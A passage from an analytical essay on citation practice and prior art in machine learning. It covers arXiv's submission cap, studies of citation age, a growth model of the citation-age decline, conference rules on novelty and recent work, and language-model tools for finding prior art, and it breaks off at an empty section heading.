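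Gault (2026) quotes arXiv's other reasons, including an increase in "thin papers of narrow scope" and "salami papers", in which researchers slice one study into several articles. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said a small proportion of authors were taking up a disproportionate share of the moderators' time, which could delay good papers for days or weeks.

Submissions reached a record 42,152 the following month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The limit may still have had an effect, because submissions rose by 4% from September, whereas computer science papers rose by 7% between the same two months of 2025. Large groups can also avoid the limit easily. It applies only to the person who submits a paper, so the science blogger telescoper (2026) expects co-authors to take turns submitting.

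Avasthi objects that the limit ties the amount of published science to how much time volunteers have, instead of to how much science people are doing. Fewer thin papers would make it easier to search for prior art, but the limit might also delay a useful negative result or a short note on an old method.

An earlier restriction may matter more. Since late 2025, arXiv has accepted computer science review articles and position papers only after peer review. A good review article is often the quickest way for a newcomer to find older work, and it now has to wait for referees, while papers on new methods do not. Screening reviews has some value too, since a careless one can mislead many readers about who deserves credit.

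### Three studies of citation age

Citation age is the number of years between a paper and a work it cites. Singh and colleagues measured it for 71,568 papers in the ACL Anthology, the online archive of language-processing research. About 62% of the cited works came from the preceding five years, and about 17% were more than ten years old. The most common citation age was one year, and beyond that the number of citations halved roughly every four years.

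The share of citations to work at least ten years old rose to about 30% in 2014, then fell to about 17.5% in 2021. Reference lists also became 42% longer over those seven years, so the average paper in 2021 probably cited only about 17% fewer old works than in 2014. Most of the fall in the share came from added recent references.

*Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?* (Nguyen and Eger, 2024) compares citation ages in natural language processing with those in other fields, using Semantic Scholar's reference lists for about 300,000 arXiv papers from 2013 to 2022 in 15 categories. The mean citation age, averaged over four AI categories, fell from just over 12 years to just under 7. It hardly changed in four other areas of computer science, and it rose in most of the categories outside computer science.

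arXiv's artificial intelligence category makes the fall look larger than it was. Its mean citation age dropped from 17.6 years in 2013 to 12.2 a year later, probably because the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence put its old proceedings on arXiv in 2013. If a paper from 1988 carries the date 2013, everything it cites appears at least 25 years old. The average for the other three categories still fell from 10.5 years to 6.6.

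Nguyen and Eger also report that only about 3% of citations in language processing in 2022 were at least ten years old, which is hard to believe given their mean age of 6.2 years. If the other citations averaged three or four years, the old ones would have to average roughly 70 to 100 years. Singh's figure of 17.5% for 2021 is far more plausible. Nguyen and Eger warn that Semantic Scholar omits some references and assigns others to the wrong paper, particularly for older publications, though they expect these errors to largely cancel out in averages.

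*Citation Amnesia* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2024) covered the longest period and the most fields. It sampled papers from 1980 to 2023 in language processing, machine learning and 20 other fields, using OpenAlex, a database of about 240 million papers. Language processing had the lowest mean citation age, at 9.4 years, followed by medicine at 9.5 and machine learning at 9.6. History had the highest, at 14.9.

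They found a recent decline in many fields. The share of citations to work more than ten years old had fallen by 12.8% in language processing since its peak in 2015, and by 5.5% in machine learning. The average for all 20 fields peaked in 2019 and then fell by 2.2%. (The paper also gives the 12.8% as a fall in mean citation age, so it is unclear which of the two it measures.)

All three studies find that language-processing papers have cited more recent work since about 2015, but the mean citation age for the field is 6.0 years in Singh's study and 9.4 in Wahle's. The studies use different databases and cover different periods, so the change within each study is more informative than the difference between them.

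### Can growth explain the fall?

Nguyen and Eger doubt that authors have become more neglectful. In a rapidly growing field most papers are recent, so even an author who picked references at random would mostly cite recent work. A simple model makes this argument testable. Suppose that the number of papers published each year grows steadily at a rate $g$, and that authors cite every earlier paper with equal probability. The number of papers of age $a$ is then proportional to $e^{-ga}$, and the mean citation age is

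$$\bar a=\frac{\int_0^\infty a\,e^{-ga}\,da}{\int_0^\infty e^{-ga}\,da}=\frac{1/g^2}{1/g}=\frac1g$$

A mean of 12 years corresponds to growth of about 8% a year, and a mean of 7 years to about 14%. Actual growth was much faster: the four AI categories received 2,960 papers in 2013 and 37,626 in 2022, an increase of about 33% a year, or $g\approx0.28$ with continuous compounding. Some of this increase came from researchers who already published but only started using arXiv during the decade. Conference submissions are not affected by this move to arXiv, and Nguyen and Eger report that submissions to the main ACL conferences rose from 664 to 3,378 over the same years, or about 20% a year ($g\approx0.18$).

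If growth had always been this fast, the model would give a mean citation age of 3.5 years with the arXiv figure and 5.5 years with the conference figure. Both are lower than the measured means, so by this comparison authors were citing older work than they would have if they had chosen papers at random.

However, the comparison overstates how much growth explains, because the literature had not always grown so fast. A better version assumes growth of 8% a year until 2013 and faster growth after that. With the arXiv growth rate, papers from the last nine years make up about 78% of the literature by 2022 and have an average age of 2.8 years. The remaining 22% have an average age of 21 years, because their average age was already twelve in 2013. The mean for all papers is about 7 years, almost exactly what Nguyen and Eger measured. With the conference growth rate, recent papers make up only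 about 65% of the literature, and the mean is about 9.5 years.

Growth could therefore explain between about half and nearly all of the fall, depending on the measure of growth. Without the anomalous artificial intelligence category, the range is similar, from about half of the fall to more than all of it.

Comparing categories also supports the growth explanation. The table uses Nguyen and Eger's counts and omits the artificial intelligence category.

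| arXiv category | Growth in papers per year, 2013–2022 | Mean citation age in 2013 | Mean citation age in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language processing | 47% | 10.9 | 6.2 |
| Computer vision | 41% | 9.5 | 5.9 |
| Machine learning | 39% | 10.9 | 7.6 |
| Cryptography and security | 22% | 9.7 | 7.6 |
| Data structures and algorithms | 6% | 13.0 | 14.2 |
| Information theory | 3% | 9.7 | 10.0 |
| High-energy physics (phenomenology) | 1% | 10.3 | 13.7 |

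Citation age fell in the four fastest-growing categories and rose in the other three. The timing also fits a link between fast growth and falling citation age. The number of papers in the AI categories grew by about 40% a year between 2013 and 2019 but by only 9% in 2022, and their citation age barely changed between 2020 and 2022.

Growth has since picked up again. *Article statistics for 2022* lists 4,635 computer science papers for January 2022. The count for January 2025 was 8,432, a rise of 22% a year. If growth is the main cause, citation age should have started falling again. None of the three studies extends past 2023, and AI may choose citations differently from people when it writes most of a paper.

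### Objections to the growth explanation

Wahle and colleagues reject growth in the number of papers as the direct cause of the decline in citation age. When they divided the mean citation age in each field by the logarithm of the number of papers published that year, the decline remained. In natural language processing it was 10.4%, compared with 12.8% before the adjustment.

The adjustment works in the wrong direction, so it does not test the explanation. If growth lowers citation age, correcting for growth should raise the later values, but dividing by a larger number lowers them further. The adjusted decline could be smaller than the original only if the number of papers in the calculation had fallen. In the model, mean citation age depends on the field's growth rate, not on its number of papers. A field growing at a steady 10% a year keeps getting larger, but its mean citation age stays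 at ten years. The weak correlation (0.19) that Wahle and colleagues found between the number of papers and citation age in language processing is therefore compatible with the growth explanation.

Their results for earlier decades are a better objection. In computer science, the number of papers and the mean citation age rose together between 2000 and 2010, with a correlation of 0.62. In a 2014 study that Singh and colleagues discuss, Alex Verstak and others at Google reported a similar trend. Between 1990 and 2013, the share of citations to work more than ten years old increased in seven of nine fields. In computer science it rose by 39%, to 28% of all citations. Verstak's group attributed this to online access and search engines such as Google Scholar. Evidently, citation age can depend on the tools for finding papers as well as on growth in the number of papers.

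Equal probability is also an unrealistic assumption, since interest in a paper usually fades. If the chance of citing a paper falls at a rate $d$ as it ages, the mean citation age becomes

$$\bar a=\frac{1}{g+d}$$

Singh's half-life of four years corresponds to $g+d\approx0.17$ and a mean age of 5.8 years, close to the measured 6.0. But we can estimate only the sum $g+d$ from reference lists. Fast growth with no loss of interest could produce the same mean as slow growth with a rapid loss of interest. Even an accurate estimate of $d$ would not measure neglect alone, because papers can lose readers for good reasons. For example, deep learning replaced many older methods in language processing after 2014, and a paper on a neural network has little reason to cite most of them.

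Authors also tend to take references from papers they already know. Singh and colleagues found that the most cited papers of the last decade cited work from an unusually narrow range of years. They suspect that these papers encouraged others to concentrate on recent work. If a famous paper omits a source, authors who take their references from it could miss that source too.

Omissions can still do harm when they result from growth in the literature. In the model, authors' interest in old papers stays constant, but the chance that a new paper cites a particular old one halves each time the literature doubles, if reference lists stay the same length. The literature doubles in about five years at 14% annual growth, and in about two and a half at the growth rate of the AI categories. A relevant paper can become harder to notice because thousands of others have appeared since.

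### Missing sources are often young

Singh and colleagues define citational amnesia as the tendency not to cite enough relevant good work from the past. They acknowledge that nobody can measure it directly, because experts would have to judge what counts as "enough", "relevant" and "good". Citation age is an indirect indicator and cannot show that an author missed a particular source.

Several cases in earlier sections involve sources too recent to count as old citations in any of the three studies. ReMax appeared seven years after the captioning paper whose baseline it repeats, and relative trajectory balance appeared seven years after Trust-PCL. The preprint on emulated fine-tuning omitted DExperts, which was then two years old. Adding a seven-year-old paper to a reference list with a mean age of seven years does not change the mean.

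A reference list can also include much older work and still omit the closest predecessor, as in the ReMax paper and the emulated fine-tuning preprint. In both cases the missing work came from a neighbouring line of research, and its age hardly explains the omission. Detecting such omissions requires comparing methods, as the earlier sections did, because an average of publication years doesn't show which relevant papers are missing.

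### Searchable and dated

Preprints also make prior art easier to find. arXiv had received 2,980,812 submissions by March 12, 2026, according to its *Monthly Submissions* (2026) page. Anyone can read a paper on arXiv without a subscription, and search engines can index its full text. In 1990, a researcher who wanted to check whether someone had already published a formula would have needed a good library and a lot of time.

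arXiv keeps every version of a paper, with dates, which makes claims about priority much easier to check. Readers can see, for example, that the GRPO and RLOO preprints were concurrent, or that an author added a missing reference later. The limit of two papers a month covers only new submissions, so authors can still post a corrected version of an old one.

arXiv's listing shows when the authors submitted each version of a paper, which may be earlier than when it became public. A paper submitted on the afternoon of December 24, 2026 will not appear until the evening of December 28 at the earliest, and moderation can add days or weeks. This delay hardly matters when two papers are seven years apart, but when rival papers appear in the same month, the one with the earlier submission date may have become public second. Conferences have their own rules for deciding which papers count as concurrent.

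## How conference review handles claims of novelty

Many of the papers compared so far went from arXiv to a conference, where reviewers had a chance to notice a missing reference. In machine learning, conferences largely take the place of journals, and the main general ones are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Language-processing papers usually go to the conferences of the ACL, which organizes reviewing through a shared system called ACL Rolling Review.

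### Who reviews a paper, and for how long

Reviewers first look through abstracts and bid on the submissions they would like to review. Software also gives each pairing of paper and reviewer an affinity score based on the reviewer's publications. At ICML, reviewers need about as much research experience as a second-year graduate student and must have been a primary author of at least two peer-reviewed papers. In 2026, the organizers aimed to give each reviewer five or six submissions. An area chair, who is at least as senior as a junior professor, oversees the reviewers and recommends a decision.

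Assigning reviewers by bids and affinity scores can reproduce the gaps between fields. An abstract about RLHF tends to attract bids from people who have published on RLHF. Someone who trained image captioning models in 2016 would recognize the greedy baseline in ReMax, but has little reason to bid on the paper and would probably get a low affinity score for it.

Reviewers also have little time. ICML gave them four weeks in 2026, or about five days per paper alongside their ordinary work. ICLR gave them about three weeks for its 2026 conference. According to ACL Rolling Review's *ARR Area Chair Guidelines*, a complete cycle takes two months and provides three reviews and a meta-review, which is the area chair's summary. In the October 2024 cycle, reviewing took just under three weeks.

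Reviewers do not know who wrote a submission, and ICML tells them not to search for it online and to read it once before searching the literature on its topic. These rules protect authors from bias but make it awkward to look for prior art, because a good search will often turn up the submission's own preprint. The *Main Track Handbook* (NeurIPS, 2026) allows authors to leave that preprint uncited, so a reviewer who finds it must work out whether it is the same work or an earlier paper by somebody else.

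NeurIPS and ICML ask reviewers to rate their own confidence from 1 to 5. Even a rating of 4 allows that the reviewer may not know some of the related work.

### What counts as original

Reviewers at NeurIPS and ICML score originality from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent), alongside three other qualities. NeurIPS tells reviewers that originality "does not necessarily require introducing an entirely new method", and that new insights from evaluating existing methods are equally valuable. ICML uses nearly the same words. By this standard, Ahmadian's RLOO paper is original even though it borrowed its baseline, because its experiments showed that most of PPO's components were unnecessary.

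Both conferences also want authors to distinguish their contribution clearly from earlier work. ICML adds that authors often don't need to cite everything relevant. Reviewers should consider whether including a missing reference would change the paper's conclusions, and may treat some omissions as minor. How serious an omission is can depend on the claim. In the ReMax paper, a reference to Rennie would not have changed the measured savings in memory and time, but it would have contradicted the description of the baseline as "new".

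NeurIPS asks reviewers who argue that a paper lacks novelty to provide references. ICLR's reviewer guide includes a good example, a review of a reinforcement learning paper. The reviewer names an earlier paper that seems to contain the second theorem and asks whether the new version extends it and whether the third theorem is completely new. The reviewer still leans towards acceptance and offers to raise the score if the authors can clarify these points.

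In April 2026, NeurIPS (2026) announced that authors would choose a contribution type for each submission, and what counts as original now depends partly on that choice. Theory papers must clearly separate their new results from earlier ones. For papers motivated by a practical use, reviewers should also consider prior work outside machine learning. A similar instruction that also covered neighbouring fields within machine learning would have suited most of the cases in the earlier sections.

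### Which recent work authors may leave out

All four venues make allowances for papers that appeared shortly before the submission deadline, but they differ in how much they allow.

| Venue | What counts as recent | What authors need not do | Preprints |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026 | Online after March 1, 2026 | Outperform it; they should still cite and discuss it | Same rule as for published papers |
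| ICML 2026 | Public less than two months before the deadline | Discuss it | Depends on the custom of the subfield |
| ICLR 2026 | Published at a peer-reviewed venue within the last two months | Compare their work with it | No comparison required, whatever the preprint's age |
| ACL | Out less than three months before the deadline | Make detailed comparisons that need new experiments or in-depth analysis | Reviewers should usually forgive a missing citation, especially of a recent or little-cited preprint |

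NeurIPS has the strictest rule on credit. A recent paper generally cannot be the reason for a rejection, but authors should compare their results with it as far as they can. This exemption does not cover papers they drew on: "Any paper that influenced the submission is considered prior work". Submissions that closely resemble a recent paper get extra scrutiny for plagiarism and missing credit. ACL likewise tells reviewers to disregard recent papers when judging novelty, unless evidence shows that they influenced the submission.

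ICLR is the most lenient because it does not count arXiv as a peer-reviewed venue. It strongly encourages authors to cite relevant work that has appeared only as a preprint if they know of it, but reviewers cannot reject a paper for failing to compare with such work, however old it is. ACL Rolling Review similarly expects authors to cite every relevant refereed publication but accepts that they may not know all unpublished work.

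These rules would excuse almost none of the omissions described earlier. Rennie's captioning paper, Trust-PCL and DExperts had all been public for far longer than three months when later papers omitted them. All three had appeared at peer-reviewed conferences, so ICLR's exemption for preprints would not have applied.

The windows for concurrent work move with the submission deadline. If a conference rejects a paper and its authors submit it elsewhere six months later, a similar paper that was too recent to count as prior art the first time may count the second time.

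### One alignment paper, rejected twice

Sun and van der Schaar (2024) include an appendix in *InverseRLignment* on how two conferences rejected the paper. They name neither conference and quote only parts of one review, so readers have only their account.

Their paper proposes aligning a language model with example answers instead of human comparisons. The usual way to use such examples is supervised fine-tuning, which they identify with behaviour cloning, a method that robotics researchers have used since at least 1991. They go further by borrowing from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from good behaviour. A program $D$ learns to tell the fine-tuned model's answers from those of the original model, and the reward for an answer is

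$$r(x,y)=\log\frac{D(y\mid x)}{1-D(y\mid x)}$$

They did not use the examples as the positive cases because GPT-4 had written them, and $D$ might have learned to recognize GPT-4's style instead of good answers. To test the reward, they used it to pick the best of several answers and asked GPT-4 to judge. On harmlessness, its picks beat those of a reward model trained on human preferences by 42% to 23%, with the rest tied. On helpfulness, its picks lost by 32% to 38%.

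According to Sun and van der Schaar, all four reviewers of their first submission voted to accept it. The conference still rejected it because it did not compare enough with SPIN, a method published as a preprint in January 2024 that also trains on example answers. Whether they could have claimed an exemption for recent work depends on the deadline and rules of the conference, which is unnamed. The current version of their paper tests DPO with the examples as preferred answers and the original model's own answers as rejected ones, which is close to the first round of SPIN.

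Rejection after four positive reviews is unusual but not extraordinary. NeurIPS now requires an area chair who overrules unanimous reviewers to write a justification as thorough as a full review. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, analyzed 50,289 ICLR submissions from 2021 to 2026. In the topics they compared, about 27% of papers with an average score near 6 out of 10 were not accepted.

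At the second conference, a reviewer recommended a very strong rejection, writing "I am unsure what exactly is novel in this work" and pointing to another anonymous submission under review at the same time. Sun and van der Schaar say that their paper had been public for more than five months before the other was submitted, and that the other did not cite it. The decision listed lack of novelty as the paper's only weakness.

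If the dates are right, the objection had the order of events backwards. Five months is longer than any of the windows in the table, so the older paper was prior art for the newer one. Anonymous review makes this mistake easy because a reviewer who obeys the rule against searching for a submission cannot discover that it has been online for months. The newer paper's omission might also have been excusable, since ICLR's current rule would not require a comparison with a paper that existed only on arXiv and at a workshop without proceedings.

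One sceptical reviewer can also influence the others. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025) found that a reviewer's initial score and the other reviewers' ratings best predicted whether the reviewer would change that score.

None of this proves that the paper was novel enough. Sun and van der Schaar claim to be the first to use inverse reinforcement learning with example answers to align large language models, and they credit the older methods they adapt. But there was closer prior art than the reviewer's example. With a perfect $D$ and equal numbers of answers from each model, the reward above becomes

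$$r(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{tuned}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{original}}(y\mid x)}$$

The reward is the one implied by DPO with $\beta=1$, and Mitchell's preprint on emulated fine-tuning had already computed it from a model before and after fine-tuning. Sun and van der Schaar cite DPO but not the emulated fine-tuning paper. A reviewer who cited this earlier work would have had a better case, though the objection would not have applied to the experiments or the explanation of which training data to use.

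### Can citing a predecessor cost acceptance?

Suppose the authors of a submission know of a close predecessor. If they cite it, reviewers may conclude that too little is new. If they leave it out, reviewers may not notice. Let $a$ be the chance of acceptance when reviewers know of no close predecessor, $b$ the chance when the authors cite one, and $c$ the chance when reviewers find one that the authors omitted. If reviewers find it with probability $q$, leaving it out improves the odds whenever

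$$(1-q)\,a+q\,c>b,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad q<\frac{a-b}{a-c}$$

With invented values of 30% for $a$, 20% for $b$ and 5% for $c$, the threshold is 40%. An author who cared only about acceptance would therefore gain by omitting the reference if reviewers caught fewer than 40% of such omissions.

This can distort the literature even if nobody is dishonest, because authors who have never heard of the predecessor get the same advantage. If reviewers catch 20% of omissions, papers without the citation have a 25% chance of acceptance in this example, compared with 20% for papers with it. Even if the two groups submit equally often, about 56% of the accepted papers will lack the citation.

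The model depends on the assumption that citing prior work lowers the odds of acceptance, which needs evidence. The official definitions of originality give authors some protection, but the instructions of both NeurIPS and ICML list "a paper with well-known results" as the first example of a strong reject. Sun and van der Schaar's second rejection is consistent with a penalty for resembling other work, but they had not cited that work, so the rejection is not evidence about the effect of citing.

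Xu and colleagues suggest that standards of novelty differ between research areas, but say that their data cannot establish this. They compared ten fast-growing topics, such as language-model agents, with ten established topics that were shrinking or growing slowly, such as graph neural networks. The fast-growing topics had an average acceptance rate of 40.5% at ICLR 2025 and 32.5% at ICLR 2026. The rates listed for the established topics average about 28% and 25%. Reviewers may find papers on newer topics more original because they have fewer predecessors. But better researchers may also have moved to the fast-growing topics, or a topic may have grown in 2026 because papers on it had done well in 2025.

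They also found no correlation between promotional words in titles and acceptance rates across topics. Advertising a paper as a breakthrough may therefore do little to get it accepted, though this result doesn't show what happens when authors play down an older source.

Psychology provides firmer evidence that acceptance rules affect what authors report. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites a comparison of ordinary papers with registered reports, which journals agree to publish before anyone knows the results. Positive results appeared in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports. Researchers may choose registered reports for riskier hypotheses, which would explain part of the gap. The comparison also covers results, not citations, so it supports the claim about citation incentives only by analogy.

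Accepted papers alone cannot show whether discussing a close predecessor affects review scores. NeurIPS accepted the DPO paper, which credited its central formula to earlier work, and ICML accepted the ReMax paper without the reference to Rennie. Conferences could test the effect directly by giving reviewers the same submission with and without a paragraph on its closest predecessor and comparing the scores. This would be feasible, since NeurIPS already runs randomized experiments on its review process.

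### A proposed track for refutations and critiques

Reviewers who miss a predecessor have few ways to correct the mistake later. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, note that large machine learning conferences have no editorial boards that can retract a paper and no regular way to attach a correction. Critics turn to blogs and social media, where an author's following can matter more than the argument. Even a published critique may reach few readers. A critique of one well-known paper on adversarial examples (inputs designed to fool a model), published in the online journal Distill, has 2% as many citations as the paper itself.

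Schaeffer and colleagues want conferences to create a peer-reviewed track for "refutations and critiques". A criticized paper's authors would take part in the review. Schaeffer and colleagues prefer this name to "reproducibility" because a result can be correct and repeatable but presented misleadingly, as rediscoveries often are. Rerunning ReMax would reproduce its savings, but it would not show who invented the baseline.

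Their example of disputed novelty is *Learning-Rate-Free Learning by D-Adaptation*, by Aaron Defazio and Konstantin Mishchenko, which won an outstanding paper award at ICML in 2023. It concerns the learning rate $\gamma$, the size of the steps a program takes during training. For a convex function whose slope never exceeds $G$, taking $n$ steps from a starting point at distance $D$ from the best solution, and averaging the points visited, leaves an error of at most

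$$\frac{D^2}{2\gamma n}+\frac{\gamma G^2}{2}$$

The best choice is $\gamma=D/(G\sqrt n)$, which reduces the bound to $DG/\sqrt n$. But nobody knows $D$ in advance, and a guess ten times too large or too small makes the bound about five times worse. D-Adaptation estimates $D$ during training.

Francesco Orabona, a researcher in the same area, objected in 2023 that the core contribution was already eight years old and that similar algorithms had stronger guarantees. Orabona also co-authored the proposal, so its description of the dispute comes from one of the parties. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that their anecdotes probably have two sides and cite this as a reason to have independent experts examine such disputes.

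Another of their examples comes from alignment. OpenAI's 2020 paper on summarization gave a formula for how far a model moves, in KL divergence, when one samples $n$ responses and keeps the best:

$$\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

Later researchers showed that the formula gives only an upper bound on the divergence. If a model always gives the same response, for example, choosing the best of four responses changes nothing and the true divergence is zero, but the formula gives 0.64. Several studies had treated the formula's result as exact. Schaeffer and colleagues know of no one who has checked whether the correct value would change those studies' results.

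Schaeffer and colleagues argue that reforming ordinary review is impractical because there are too few qualified reviewers and they have too little time, but their proposed track would draw on the same reviewers. Someone submitting a critique could spend months preparing it, while the referees might have only a few weeks to decide whether an eight-year-old proof already contains a theorem claimed as new. Researchers could also use the track to attack rivals, and an unfair accusation would do more damage in a prestigious venue. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest a trial, which could show how serious these problems are.

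In 2026, NeurIPS made negative results one of its contribution types. These papers must contradict a widely held belief and change how researchers approach an important question. A paper showing that a celebrated method is old might qualify, but the category is mainly for methods and ideas that fail. Its standard of originality is also deliberately high, so a short note correcting the credit for a formula would have little chance of acceptance.

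ICLR already lets researchers point out overlooked papers, including their own, while reviewers are still deliberating. From October 29 to November 11, 2026, anyone with an account could comment publicly, under their own name, on submissions to the 2027 conference. Schaeffer and colleagues object that few people see these comments and that the comments carry little weight. This objection is stronger after a paper has appeared than while it is under review.

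Other recent changes aim to reduce the load on reviewers. ICLR explains that early-career researchers may be unable to judge whether a finding is new, and that a fast-growing field can have too few experts to review all its papers. It now limits each author to 20 submissions, only one of which may have no author qualified to review. In 2026, about 20% of submissions had no author on the reviewing committee. Since October 2026, ACL Rolling Review has capped submissions at the number its reviewers can handle.

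### Are reviews getting worse?

Some reviews may no longer involve much human judgment. Lee reports that Pangram Labs, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, estimated that 21% of the 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026 were written entirely by AI. The estimate depends on the detector's accuracy, and AI-written reviews are not necessarily bad.

In *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?*, Kuznetsov, Nayak and colleagues (2026) studied reviews from ICLR, NeurIPS and ACL Rolling Review and found no consistent decline in median quality across venues and years. They measured how much a review contains, how easily authors can act on it, and how closely its criticisms are tied to specific evidence. For each of these, they used one simple measure, such as length or the number of requests, and one based on a language model. The scores agreed moderately to strongly with human ratings.

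The two findings are compatible because a median can hide a large group of poor reviews. Even if 21% of reviews were worse than all the others, the overall median would fall only to the 37th percentile of the rest. AI-written reviews might also do well on these measures, since a chatbot can easily produce a long list of specific requests that refer to sections and figures.

Neither finding measures how well reviewers recognize prior art. A review can be long, practical and full of references to the submission, and still miss the most relevant earlier paper. The simple measure of evidence counts only links to the submission itself, so it would not count a reviewer's mention of a forgotten paper from 2016. A better test would start from accepted papers known to have missed an earlier paper and check whether any reviewer mentioned it. ICLR makes its reviews public, so researchers could try this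 without special access.

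## Finding prior art with language models

A reviewer with five days for a submission can read only a few earlier papers closely. A program built on a language model can find hundreds and compare dozens of them with the submission. Since 2025, several groups have built such programs to help reviewers judge novelty. Most of these programs extract a paper's claims, search for earlier papers that might contain them, compare those papers with the submission, and write a report with citations.

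### From claims to a report

*Beyond "Not Novel Enough"* (Afzal, Nakov and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built for this job. It takes the title, abstract, reference list and citing sentences from a submission. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then writes five keyword queries, which the system runs on Semantic Scholar. The system adds the results to the papers the submission already cites and removes anything newer than the submission.

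The program then ranks the candidates. One model converts each title and abstract into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts on similar subjects. A language model reorders the closest matches by their methods, problems and claims, and the program keeps the top 20. GPT-4.1 reads the title, abstract and introduction of each paper, lists its methods, results and claims of novelty, and summarizes how the papers relate. Finally, it compares the submission's claims with this summary and writes a paragraph like one in a review.

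*OpenNovelty* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares the full texts of papers, because titles and abstracts leave out technical details. The system searches separately for the paper's task and for each claimed contribution, and rewords every query twice in other academic terms. For one paper on training AI agents, 12 queries returned 2,328 results, which filtering reduced to 73 papers. The system then writes a report that quotes passages as evidence, and checks each quotation against the source. Zhang and colleagues have published reports on more than 500 ICLR submissions.

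### Agreement with reviewers

Afzal and colleagues tested their system on 182 ICLR 2025 submissions whose reviewers had discussed novelty at length. Its conclusions matched those of the human reviewers 75.3% of the time, and its reasons matched 86.5% of the time. Pairs of human reviewers agreed with each other less often, 62.8% of the time on conclusions and 65.1% on reasons.

The comparison probably overstates the system's performance. GPT-4.1 wrote the assessments, turned the reviewers' scattered comments into the reference texts, and judged whether the assessments matched those texts. The researchers had also based their instructions to the model on reviews of the same 182 papers. The result was more modest when three PhD students compared assessments side by side. They preferred the system's assessment to a human reviewer's in 36% of cases and called 41% a tie.

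Afzal and colleagues also checked 50 of the system's factual statements by hand and found 34 accurate, 14 partly accurate and two wrong. Most of the partly accurate ones described a method correctly but gave the wrong author or year. Such errors are minor in an ordinary review but matter more in a prior-art search, where a wrong year can reverse a judgment about who came first.

A more serious weakness for finding lost sources is that the system depends on a submission's own reference list, which in cases of uncited reuse omits the relevant paper. In a test on 100 submissions, keyword search alone found only 32% of the ten papers that the full system ranked highest. The system flags relevant uncited work but bases its main assessment on cited papers, because it can compare those with the submission's description of them.

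Agreement with reviewers is also a poor measure of whether a program has found prior art. *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (Liu and Zhai, 2026) examined RAG-Novelty, a program that rates a paper's novelty after retrieving similar papers. On papers that ICLR reviewers had rated unusually high or low for novelty, the program's scores correlated with the reviewers' at 0.69. The correlation was still 0.68 when Liu and Zhai replaced the literature retrieved for each paper with literature retrieved for a different one, so the program was apparently judging how good the abstract sounded.

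### Planting the prior art

To test novelty checks without relying on human ratings, Liu and Zhai created the prior art themselves. They took a paper and a pool of earlier papers on the same task, then added either an exact copy or a paraphrase of the paper to the pool. In a harder version, they reworded the paper's individual claims and inserted each into a different earlier paper. A working novelty check should detect the overlap in all three cases.

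On this test, which used 50 papers on drug discovery and 50 on code generation, OpenNovelty identified every exact copy, 96–100% of the paraphrases and 76–78% of the cases with claims spread over several papers. It raised no false alarms on 99 papers without planted sources. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026), a survey of automated research, cites the result as evidence that such tools can detect known results.

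Zero false alarms in 99 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, which would mean 300 wrongly flagged papers in 10,000. The zero count also covers only the planted sources. When nothing was planted, OpenNovelty still marked 12% of claimed contributions as already published, and the experiment does not show how many of those verdicts were right.

The test was easier than a real search because each pool held only one or two thousand papers, all on the same task as the paper being examined. It therefore did not cover methods that move from one task to another, such as from image captioning to language models.

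Liu and Zhai also collected 197 real cases in which an ICLR reviewer disputed a paper's novelty and named the earlier work. They did not try OpenNovelty on these. Of the simpler programs they did try, one scores a paper $P$ by its distance to the nearest paper in the pool $C$:

$$s(P,C)=\min_{Q\in C} d(P,Q)$$

This program had detected every exact copy, but adding the reviewer's source lowered its score in only 25% of the real cases. Adding an earlier paper $Y$ lowers the score only if $Y$ is closer to $P$ than any other paper in the pool. A paper can contain the decisive precedent without being the most similar overall, and the source that reviewers named was typically about the eighth closest.

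### Same method, different task

Models are better at judging whether two papers address the same task than whether they use the same method. Gusev and Bernal Neira report this from NovGauge, a 2026 benchmark in which 18 models were given a paper and a possible earlier source. The models had both texts, so a failed search cannot explain the difference. Information Matters' *Can AI Really Understand Scientific Novelty?* (2026) describes a similar weakness in another benchmark, where models recognized high-level ideas but struggled with fine distinctions.

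This is probably because authors state their task in the title and abstract, in terms common in their field. A method may be recognizable only from an equation, and comparing equations can take algebra, as it did for Trust-PCL and relative trajectory balance. Zhang and colleagues list mathematical formulas among OpenNovelty's limitations, so even a full-text comparison may miss such a match.

Language models are worst at recognizing prior art when a paper applies an old method to a new task. A check that relies on the task would classify the ReMax paper and Rennie's captioning paper as unrelated, although they share a baseline.

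The search can fail for the same reason. *ScholarPeer* (Goyal, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) describes a reviewing system of the same name, which includes an agent that looks for missing comparisons by searching for the best current methods on the benchmarks used in the paper under review. This is a sensible way to find a missing competitor, and a full review costs only about $1.20. But a 2016 captioning method has no results on a benchmark for chatbots, so this search would not find it.

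A search for prior art on ReMax would work better if the query left out the application and just said "REINFORCE with the reward of the greedy output as baseline". OpenNovelty's separate queries for each contribution come close to this if they describe the contribution by its mechanism. Chatbots can also suggest prior art from memory, as Gemini did when it named VIMCO to Luo.

A model's failure to find prior work is weak evidence that none exists. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a benchmark on which models found fewer than a tenth of the hardest targets among three million papers, and a tool for mathematics that missed an earlier source because the source was not in its index. The models in that benchmark are no longer current, but even a better model cannot retrieve a document that its search engine does not index. The instructions for *NoveltyScope* (2026), another automated checker, forbid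 treating a failure to find prior work as evidence of novelty.

### When a near match sounds like a match

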